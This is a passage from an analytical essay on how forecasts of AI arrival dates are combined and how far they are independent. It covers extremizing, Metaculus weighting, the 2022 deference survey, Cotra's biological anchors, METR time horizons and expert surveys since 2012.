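The right power depends on how much of the forecasters' information overlaps. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), a simple average works well when forecasters all use the same information, and a method closer to voting works well when their information doesn't overlap. Suppose ten forecasters start from even odds and each concludes that an event is 2/3 likely. The combined forecast should be 2/3 if they all read the same report, but 99.9% if each has separate evidence, because their individual odds of 2:1 multiply to 1,024:1.

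Extremizing has often improved averages. But *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters needs little or no extremizing, because the members are knowledgeable and have already shared what they know. The same reasoning applies to small groups that forecast AI together. Most AI researchers also read the same papers and see the same benchmark results, which is another reason to extremize only slightly, although employees of rival companies may know things that outsiders do not, which is a reason to extremize more.

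Forecasters normally choose the power by checking which one would have worked best on resolved questions. This is risky even for short-term questions, because a crowd's calibration changes. Metaculus users were markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a correction suited to the early years would have been too strong later. For AGI there are no resolved questions, and forecasters with separate information about next year may rely on the same few arguments about 2050.

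Even with the right power, extremizing would not move the 50% date, which is the one most readers look at. Odds of 1:1 stay at 1:1 when raised to any power, so ESPAI's combined forecast would still reach 50% in 2047. The curve would only become steeper. With a power of two, for instance, the new 20% date would be the year the old curve reached 33%, and the new 80% date would be the year it reached 67%.

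This kind of extremizing takes 50% as everyone's starting point, which makes little sense for a timeline. Suppose researchers would have given HLMI by 2047 a 20% chance before considering their own evidence, and now give it 50%. Their evidence has multiplied the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. If two of them had entirely separate evidence, combining it should multiply the odds by four again, to 4:1, or 80%. Correcting for dependence could therefore make the median date much earlier, but doing so requires knowing the starting point.

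The same problem arises for forecasts of a number, such as a year. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends the method to this case and finds that it helps most when forecasters' information overlaps little. The correction moves the average away from what people expected at the outset. Doubling the distance would change an average of 2047 to 2034 if that starting point was ESPAI's 2022 date of 2060, or to 2044 if it was Cotra's 2050. Researchers do not agree on which starting point to use.

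### Asking people what others will say

Two methods estimate the shared information from the forecasters themselves. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people to answer a question and estimate the share of other people who would give each answer. One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because the city is large and famous.

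Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 60% say yes, and on average respondents predict that 75% will. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, so they predict a lot of yes answers. Those who say yes have no reason to expect much disagreement. The method picks "no" because 40% gave that answer, more than the 25% predicted. Across questions on several subjects, this "surprisingly popular" rule made about a fifth fewer mistakes than a majority vote.

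Palley and Soll (2019) developed a similar method for numerical estimates in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. The forecasters in the earlier example publish an average of 2035 because they give equal weight to a public expectation of 2040 and private evidence that averages 2030. Under this method, each of them also predicts the average of the others' forecasts. A forecaster whose best estimate is 2035 will expect the others' private evidence to average 2035. Since they also give 2040 equal weight, she will expect them to publish an average of 2037.5.

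The predictions are closer to the public expectation than the forecasts are, which shows the direction in which shared information shifts the average. Palley and Soll's simplest correction moves the average forecast away from the average prediction by the gap between them, from 2035 to 2032.5. The full correction in this example would be twice as large, giving 2030, but the organiser would have to know how much weight forecasters gave to their private evidence.

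Both methods assume that people answer honestly and have a reasonable idea of what others know. The surprisingly popular rule also assumes that people who know they are in a minority tend to be better informed. That holds for questions about state capitals. Someone who expects AGI within two years usually knows that most people disagree, but so does someone with a baseless fringe theory. Suppose 30% of researchers said HLMI would arrive before 2035 and respondents had predicted that only 20% would. The rule would pick "before 2035" whether the minority had seen unpublished results or had only read one another's posts.

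Organisers could still try these methods with little extra work. Some ESPAI respondents already report how much they disagree with the typical researcher, but they choose from words, not years. LEAP panellists predict how the panel will vote in the future, not what its members forecast today. Either survey could add a question about the median date that other respondents will give.

Respondents' predictions of the others' median would be hard to interpret, because earlier results are public. In 2023, a respondent could have looked up the previous edition and entered 2060. If most people had done so, the simplest correction would have moved the combined date from 2047 to 2034, though the gap between the predictions and the forecasts might have reflected only a year of striking AI progress. The question would work better for a milestone with no published forecast.

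None of these methods can remove an error that everyone shares, because they correct only for counting the same evidence more than once.

### How Metaculus combines and hides forecasts

Metaculus users forecast at different times, so the site's community prediction counts only each person's latest forecast and gives newer ones more weight. The site numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n. On yes-or-no questions, the community prediction is the weighted median. On questions about dates, the site applies the same weights to users' whole probability distributions.

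These weights heavily favour recent forecasts. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest 12 have about half the total weight. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that a substantial change in the community prediction requires new or updated forecasts from about the square root of the number of forecasters, which is 20 people on a question with 400. When the displayed date for AGI jumps after a big announcement, perhaps only one forecaster in twenty has changed their mind.

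The site also withdraws old forecasts automatically unless users confirm them, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. This keeps forecasts on short questions recent, but on an AGI question that stays open for 30 years, a forecast can remain for three years without being confirmed.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also ran a more elaborate method, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with better records and, as Metaculus describes it, extremized the result. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. A gain that small on questions with known outcomes gives little reason to expect more from such corrections on AGI.

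Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens because, it says, the first few forecasts might otherwise bias later ones. Banerjee's restaurant example describes the same problem. Until 2020, one user could reveal the prediction by forecasting ten times. Metaculus then changed the rule and required forecasts from ten different users. Users can also choose to keep the prediction hidden from themselves.

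The median also offers some protection. A user who copies the displayed median doesn't change it, whereas a few people with extreme views can move an average. Spiro notes that the median might not visibly move if only a minority of users copied a chatbot's forecasts. The site excludes bots by default, but it can't exclude people who consult a chatbot before forecasting.

Copying still does harm because each copied forecast adds weight at the current median, which later users with new evidence have to outweigh before the median moves. Copying also makes the crowd look larger and more united than it is.

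Hiding the prediction at first and favouring recent forecasts both make sense, but together they leave little independent opinion in the result. The forecasts made while the prediction is hidden are the most independent, but they are also the oldest. On the question with 100 forecasters, the first ten forecasts would together have about 0.03% of the weight if they were never updated, and any forecasters who did update could see the community prediction by then. A question about AGI stays open for many years, so almost all of the weight goes to forecasts from people who could already see the crowd's date.

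## Whom AI forecasters follow and which data they share

Even before they see a community prediction, many AI forecasters have read the same few reports and relied on the same measurements, and many know one another. In 2022, some of them tried to find out how many independent opinions the dates they kept hearing were based on.

### The 2022 deference survey

In October 2022, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and the discussion site LessWrong, invited readers to take a short survey on whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Anyone could respond, and 91 people did. Respondents could also answer "inside view", meaning they relied on an opinion they had worked out themselves.

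The two most common survey answers were "inside view" and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Each was given at least twice as often as any of the others. The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo, who had suggested the survey; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of them at least twice as often as anyone lower on the list. The organisers also scored the answers with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

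Some of these people rely on similar assumptions, so the organisers also counted them in clusters. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, and so included three of the five most-named people.

Metaculus and the ESPAI surveys got little weight. A commenter on the results had expected both to get more but thought the low weight was probably right, partly because many ESPAI respondents seem to hold inconsistent views.

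The organisers warned that their sample was probably not representative even of the two forums' users. They asked respondents for names, but not how much weight they gave to each. They also let respondents decide how much they had to think about someone else's view before it counted as their own.

Respondents probably overstated their independence too. Having an inside view is prestigious on these forums, so people who thought they had one had more reason to take part. Anonymity does not remove this bias, because people may not want to admit even to themselves that they are following someone else. One respondent later wrote that they might well have answered "inside view" when they really had confusion and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They traced much of their timeline to Cotra's dates of 2040 and 2050 and to Kokotajlo's figures of five and seven years.

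### Counting the same opinion more than once

People in this community often ask one another for their timelines, and the usual reply is a bare number such as "median 2040". The post that launched the survey was a response to this habit. Its author suspected that few of the people who give such numbers have worked them out. Listeners then treat each number as independent evidence, although all of them may trace back to "the same (e.g.) ten people". The figure of ten was only an illustration, and nobody has counted how many people the numbers actually come from.

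If the suspicion is right, forecasters will be too confident in their dates, because they think they have more evidence than they do. Groups whose members mostly talk to one another may also settle on similar dates without good reason. Forecasters may choose badly whom to trust, since nobody asks them to explain the choice.

Copying can reduce the effective number of forecasters, which is the number of independent forecasts whose average would be equally accurate. Suppose that 100 people each repeat the date of one of ten original forecasters, whose errors are independent. If ten people follow each forecaster, the effective number is ten. If half of the people follow the most popular forecaster and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, it is only 3.6. With the same split, a correlation of 0.2 between the original forecasters' errors lowers it to 2.4.

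A commenter on the post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. They believed this because smart people they trusted said so. The commenter tracked down a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the threshold about a year later. The dozen or so opinions may have amounted to only one independent opinion, though a well-informed one.

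The post proposes that people state their sources along with their dates. For example, someone might say that they defer to Cotra, that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into her model and got 2030, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. Listeners can then avoid counting Cotra's opinion twice.

### When following someone is sensible

Most people who need a date for an AI milestone have no time to study the subject, and copying someone better informed will usually make their forecasts more accurate. But a commenter pointed out that people who replace their own reasoning with an expert's number no longer know what it depends on, so they cannot tell which news should change it.

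Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by keeping two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's views. Suppose a forecaster's own reasoning gives a date of 2045, but she trusts an expert who says 2035. She can plan around a date close to 2035 while telling other forecasters that her independent impression is 2045. If she told them 2035, anyone who had also heard the expert would count the expert's opinion twice. The commenter who recommended this approach conceded that it is hard in practice because the two numbers tend to blend over time.

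Hearing reasons as well as dates does not fully solve the problem either. Another commenter argued that a person who hears "AI is N years away because of X" may believe that X convinced her when she was really trusting the speaker. Speakers also tend to mention the arguments that support their own view. The post's author replied that adopting an argument one finds persuasive is not deference. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the resulting forecasts are still not independent, because two people persuaded by the same flawed argument will be wrong in the same direction even if neither deferred.

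A group can also converge by rejecting the same outsiders. One commenter gave the example of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that deep learning can lead to AGI. If nobody in a community takes him seriously, its members might react to his doubts by moving their AGI forecasts earlier.

Another proposal in the comments was an experiment to measure how people defer. Researchers would ask for a probability, show respondents someone else's, and ask again. They would compare the second answer with a benchmark, the product of the two people's odds. By this benchmark, a person at 25% (odds of 1:3) who sees a forecast of 67% (odds of 2:1) should move to 40% (odds of 2:3). As with extremizing, following the benchmark would make people move too far if both had read the same report.

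Forecasters could not have agreed on one date merely by deferring to the most frequently named people, because those people disagreed with one another. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. They had not converged even though each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question and had long known the same arguments.

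### How one estimate reached several forecasts

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) was a common starting point for debates in the early 2020s about when advanced AI would arrive. It uses computing power to forecast a date in three steps.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. The anchors include the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. They range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, and Cotra weighted them by her own judgment.
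2. Project how much computation developers will be able to use. This depends on their spending, the price of chips, and algorithmic progress, which lets them achieve the same result with less computation.
3. Find the year in which the available computation reaches the requirement.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

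Epoch AI's review of AI timelines shows the influence of the biological anchors report. Epoch's staff rated how much they trusted each forecast, and they gave the report half of the total weight across the five explicit models. They rated judgment-based forecasts separately.

| Forecast | Median | Weight from Epoch AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2043 | 0.40 |
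| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast, 2022 | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 0.12 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 2059 | 0.08 |

Epoch AI's staff trusted Metaculus more than the forum users did, and Cotra less. The top three forecasts, which have 80% of the weight and medians within four years of one another, are closely linked. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus, and Cotra derived her 2022 forecast from her own model. A commenter on Epoch AI's LessWrong post saw "a severe echo chamber effect", writing that Metaculus and Samotsvety already took biological anchors into account and that Karnofsky and Cotra influenced each other heavily in conversation.

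This claim seems too strong if it means that forecasters simply copied the biological anchors model. The Metaculus and Samotsvety medians were about a decade earlier than the model's 2052, so their members must have used other information or changed the inputs. But nobody has measured how much weight they gave the model.

Other forecasters built directly on Cotra's model. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* converted superforecasters' answers from the 2022 tournament into timelines by entering them into the model, so the resulting dates depend partly on Cotra's assumptions as well as on the superforecasters' opinions.

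Cotra and Davidson both assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective by Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, found that the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which measured progress on six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, and she assumed somewhat slower progress than it found. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

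Errors in a growth rate compound, so they matter more than errors in the anchors. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computation of the largest model in 2020. Developers would reach that level in about 2042 at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, and in about 2032 at the 10.7-fold growth that Alexander reports. Correcting only the algorithmic part of the growth rate gives 2033. Overestimating the requirement tenfold would delay the expected date by less than two years at the slower rate.

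Davidson's model had the same error as Cotra's, so their agreement on a date after 2040 was not independent evidence for it. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes this diagnosis and attributes much of the recent speed-up to techniques that use more computation when a model is answering, which Cotra's model left out. If so, the corrected model may reach a plausible date partly for the wrong reasons.

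One commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested that Cotra's date may have come from social pressure, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that only one usable study existed at the time, which left her little room to choose. The commenter pointed out that in 2022 Cotra made about five changes to her model, all of which shortened her timeline, and that she attributed them largely to thinking and talking with people, not to events. Evidently, there had been other defensible ways to reach an earlier date in 2020. This is weak evidence of herding, though, because someone who thinks harder about a model with a real error will also tend to move toward the truth.

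### METR's time horizon

By 2025 and 2026, many forecasters were starting from METR's time horizon instead. To get a date from it, they need the current horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon required for AGI or some other milestone. If the current horizon is 6 hours and the milestone requires 192 hours, a little over a working month, the horizon has to double five times. That takes 35 months if it doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate, and 20 months if it doubles every four.

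*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, starts from METR's revised data, which showed time horizons growing about tenfold a year. Its author expected growth to slow but still thought the trend suggested a median of about three years until AGI. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and Lifland work on, originally used time horizons to set how much effective computation an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers.

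METR has acknowledged that these measurements are fragile. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by a METR staff member, reports that correcting a modelling mistake cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That reduction alone would delay a forecast by only one or two months. The correction affected older models less, so it also made the trend slightly less steep, which would delay the forecast a little more.

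A larger problem is that the tests have become too easy for the best AI models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that these models can do almost all of them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

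Forecasters who start from these figures can misread them in the same way, as well as share the same error. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the measure's creators warns that a time horizon measures human working time, not how long an AI can work by itself. Two forecasters who treat a one-month horizon as the ability to replace an employee may agree only because they made the same mistake.

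### Three methods in one model

The AI Futures Project tried to reduce its dependence on METR. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of setting the computation the project's model requires. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI).

Their simplest uplift calculation shows how deference can enter a quantitative forecast. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, an extra speed of 1 from AI, and the uplift needed to replace engineers at 20, an extra speed of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the extra speed doubled about every 3.6 months, which would give a date in late 2027. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and got May 2028. Deference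 accounts for up to six months of the forecast. Because he explained this choice, readers can allow for it, as the 2022 post recommended.

When the three methods gave similar dates in the full model, Kokotajlo wrote that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident. The methods use different data, so an error in METR's tests would no longer affect all of them. But each method only determines how capable an AI must be to replace the engineers. The same model then projects when AI will be that capable, and the same people guess the parameters. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his.

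The three forecasters used the same model, but their median dates for this milestone ranged from November 2027 to January 2030 because they chose different parameters and adjusted the model's output by different amounts.

### How independent are surveys, markets and compute models?

Sarma and colleagues claim that a shift in forecasts is stronger evidence when it appears across independent methods. Their claim concerns three main kinds of forecast: surveys of AI researchers, forecasting platforms and compute models. The surveys are probably the most independent. ESPAI respondents answer alone, and most come from outside the small community that took the deference survey. But ESPAI's HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's launch, and users of forecasting platforms saw the same news. Those users could also read the surveys and the compute models.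 Compute models have few authors, who set many inputs by judgment. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated the two most influential ones.

The methods agree on direction but not on a date. ESPAI's 2023 date for HLMI was 2047, while the Metaculus forecast in early 2026 was about 2033 for an easier definition of AGI. Agreement on direction alone is weak evidence. If three methods were each equally likely to move earlier or later, independently of one another, all three would move the same way a quarter of the time, and more often if they responded to the same events. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, three methods would provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

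Still, movement towards earlier dates is more informative than movement towards later ones, because a median should drift later with each year that passes without AGI, if nothing else changes. The hypothetical forecaster at the start, whose median was 2030, would move to 2032 if 2027 passed without AGI and she learned nothing else. The estimates from all three methods moved earlier, so forecasters must have learned something that outweighed this drift or influenced one another. The measured growth in computation and algorithmic efficiency supports the first explanation, since these figures do not depend on anyone's opinion about AGI.

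Elsewhere in their review, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers not to average forecasts as if each were an independent data point. They also point out that the companies that invest most in AI often name the earliest dates, so their spending and forecasts reinforce each other and do not provide independent confirmation.

The RAND review is less careful with a European policy assessment that put AGI plausibly between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. It describes the assessment as independent, but RAND published that too, and it reviewed the same evidence. Cotra and Kokotajlo both gave feedback on the RAND review. Consulting them was sensible, as was consulting Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to transform the economy much more slowly. But their involvement is another example of how few people contribute to many of the documents in this field.

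Epoch AI's review includes a method that shares fewer inputs with other forecasts. Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next ones will succeed from little more than the amount of research done. Its median forecast is after 2100. The commenter who complained of an echo chamber trusted the model much more because it relies less on shared inputs. But it avoids the errors common to other forecasts mainly by leaving out the evidence they use, including what AI systems can already do.

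## How AI timelines have moved since 2012

Forecasts collected over many years can reveal patterns that a single round cannot. If forecasters follow one another, their dates should converge after forecasts are published. If they are attached to a particular year, they should keep predicting that year as time passes. If they habitually place AI a comfortable distance away, their predicted date should get later by about a year every year.

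### Public predictions before 2012

The best-known evidence that people habitually predict that AI is a fixed number of years away comes from a collection of public statements. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range and interpreting phrases like "within thirty years."

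The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a researcher who says "20 years" gets credit for working on something that will matter soon, and will probably have retired before anyone can prove her wrong. Two researchers could both choose 20 years for this reason without having heard of each other.

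This is weak evidence of a preference for that range, as Armstrong and Sotala say. A smooth spread of waiting times with a median of 30 years would put about a fifth of predictions in the range, so the excess is only about 15 predictions. Rounding could explain much of the excess, because "in 20 years" and "in 25 years" both fall in the range.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts were no different from non-experts, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 others fell in the window. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this comparison to a spreadsheet error, which both men accept. The column they read as "expert" recorded how the predictor arrived at a date. AI researchers who gave reasons could count as non-experts, and non-experts who relied on expert opinion could count as experts. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist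 Rodney Brooks, were counted in both groups.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions using a cleaned dataset and proper categories.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, though the samples are tiny, with the 54% representing about seven people. The cluster also looks looser, because the wider window of 10 to 25 years holds no larger a share than the original window did. Nine years after Grace's correction, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cited the finding that expert and non-expert predictions are indistinguishable as a reason for caution about timelines. Such caution is good advice even without that finding.

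AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how cleaning reduced the 95 entries to 65. The editors removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. Some of the apparent agreement in the original therefore came from counting one opinion more than once. Among the remaining predictions, those from before and after 2000 had similar waits between the prediction and the predicted date, as we would expect if forecasters habitually place AI about the same number of years away. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all with waits below the median of 30 years.

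The database also allowed a test of the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict exciting technologies for the end of their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly, then an editor at *Wired*, named the law after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly plotted predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers and found that they matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data.

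Predictions of human-level AI do not fit the Maes-Garreau law. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected end of the predictor's life. The law also implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but in the cleaned dataset the correlation between age and waiting time was −0.017, practically zero. This is evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but AI Impacts points out that the law might still apply to mind uploading, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI.

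### What the surveys recorded

People with surprising views have more reason to publish them, so public statements are a skewed sample of opinion. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey medians were roughly a decade later.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, about four in five of those who voted said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, the median forecast among 21 people at a conference on AGI was that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to seem human in conversation, by 2040.

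In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried to cover several camps with a survey that ran from November 2012 to 2013. They approached attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. Of 549 people, 170 replied. The groups' median dates were 2048, 2040, 2050 and 2050 respectively, and the overall median was 2040. The overall figure matches the AGI group's partly because that group supplied 72 of the replies, with a response rate of 65% compared with 10% for the Greek association.

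The table compares this survey with later ones. Each date is the year by which respondents, taken together, thought the milestone 50% likely.

| Survey | What respondents dated | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| ESPAI 2016 | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 |
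| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |
| ESPAI 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | 37 |
| ESPAI 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2019 survey. ESPAI's fourth edition took place in 2024, but AI Impacts still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

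Müller and Bostrom wrote that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when one asks. Their own result was 27 years, and the 2023 and 2026 surveys both gave 24. The surveys in between do not fit this pattern. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date stayed at about 2060 while the wait fell from 45 years to 37.

### Why mid-century dates persisted

Although the forecast stayed at 2060 for six years, as a focal date would, the surveys contain evidence for a more ordinary explanation. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues went back to the 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 and were able to match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. These 49 people saw the same 2016 definition of HLMI again, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant in so small a group.

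The newly recruited respondents gave 2060 for a milestone with a lower bar. The researchers also recalculated the 2016 date with their own aggregation method, got 2058, and concluded that opinion had been stable. But if people who kept the same definition really did move later, the stability could be a coincidence, with the easier definition bringing the date forward about as much as growing pessimism pushed it back. A group of only 49 people is too small to be sure, but the 16-year difference between the two groups in 2019 is in the direction expected from their definitions.

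The 49 also provide a rare, if weak, test of whether published dates influence researchers' forecasts. They had taken part in the 2016 survey, and the paper reporting it was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts. Many of them had probably seen its headline date, which was close to their own group's earlier answer. Anchoring should have kept them near that date, but their group's new answer was 14 years later than its earlier one.

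Meanwhile, forecasts for nearer milestones moved earlier. Respondents in 2016 expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while those in 2019 expected one by 2034. Researchers could evidently shift their forecasts for language models by decades without bringing forward their date for human-level AI.

Forecasts show signs of rounding where organisers asked for a calendar year. Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose from a list of years from 2012 to 5000, and three of the four group medians ended in a zero. If every final digit were equally likely, that would happen in fewer than one in 200 surveys. LEAP also asks for a year, and its median expert answered 2050, but its median superforecaster answered 2047. ESPAI does not ask for a calendar year, so its respondents had no particular reason to favour 2060.

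The surveys' dates range from 2040 to 2061, whereas rounding to the nearest decade shifts an answer by at most five years. The surveys therefore agree only loosely on "mid-century", probably more because of their mixture of definitions and respondents than because of the appeal of 2050.

### The fall between 2022 and 2023

Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. The expected wait for each milestone fell by more than a third. Over the previous six years, the HLMI date had barely changed and the FAOL date had moved later, from the 2136 that Grace and colleagues report for 2016.

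Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. The two editions had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Respondents also did not report a recent change in their own fields. The share who said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023.

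The big shift in the distant dates therefore probably came from outside the respondents' own work. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released and many prominent researchers signed two widely publicised open letters about AI risk. ChatGPT was evidence about the technology, while the letters were mostly evidence of what other people thought, so a respondent who moved because of them was deferring to others. The survey data cannot separate these two influences. A sceptic could add that a question about a career is too coarse to detect one unusual year.

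### The Metaculus forecast

The combined forecast on Metaculus has moved much further than the survey forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's AGI forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even on the version of the question that includes robotics. That version requires a single system that can pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from its instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

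The Metaculus forecast had been 50 years, close to ESPAI's first figure of 45. Metaculus users then shortened their forecast much more than the surveyed researchers did, so they cannot simply have been copying the surveys. The researchers did not fully follow Metaculus either. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, because passing Metaculus's fixed list of tests is easier than doing every task, as ESPAI requires.

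Metaculus users might still have followed someone else, such as the heads of AI companies or one another. Timing could help to show whether they were following others or responding to events, but a company often releases a model and makes a prediction on the same day. It would be more informative to look at publications that contain only a model or only a prediction. ESPAI's respondents answered in October 2023, and the results, published the following January, contained no new information about the technology. If the Metaculus date had jumped in the days after publication, and no important model had appeared that week, deference to the survey would be the likely cause.

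The opposite case is a measurement that comes without a forecast. On 8 May 2026, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, at 80% success, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If forecasts changed soon afterwards, that would suggest that forecasters respond to evidence. LEAP's organisers are well placed to check, because the survey that produced the 2050 date was open from 20 April to 11 May. They could compare panellists who answered before and after the measurement, although people who answer at the last minute may differ in other ways.

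A few dozen active users can move the forecast date on Metaculus, so even a clear jump would need careful interpretation. The forecast has also moved in both directions. In 2025 it was five years away, or 2030, but by early 2026 it was about 2033, though the two figures may refer to different versions of the question.

Timelines in public predictions have shortened along with the Metaculus forecast. *2025 in AI predictions*, the latest in a series of yearly reviews, reports a significant cluster of people who expected very large effects from AI by 2030, about five years ahead. The cluster in Armstrong and Sotala's database was 16 to 25 years ahead. The old explanation, that forecasters choose dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong, does not explain predictions that will be tested within a few years. An incentive to attract attention or investment would fit better, as would a sincere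 change of mind.

### Four stages of argument

In most of these records, nobody knows which other forecasts a person had seen. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran in four stages from June to October 2022, controlled this directly. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly in AI and other sources of risk, forecast the chances of catastrophe and of developments in technology.

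1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to debate each other.
4. Each team read the forecasts and arguments of another team and could revise its own.

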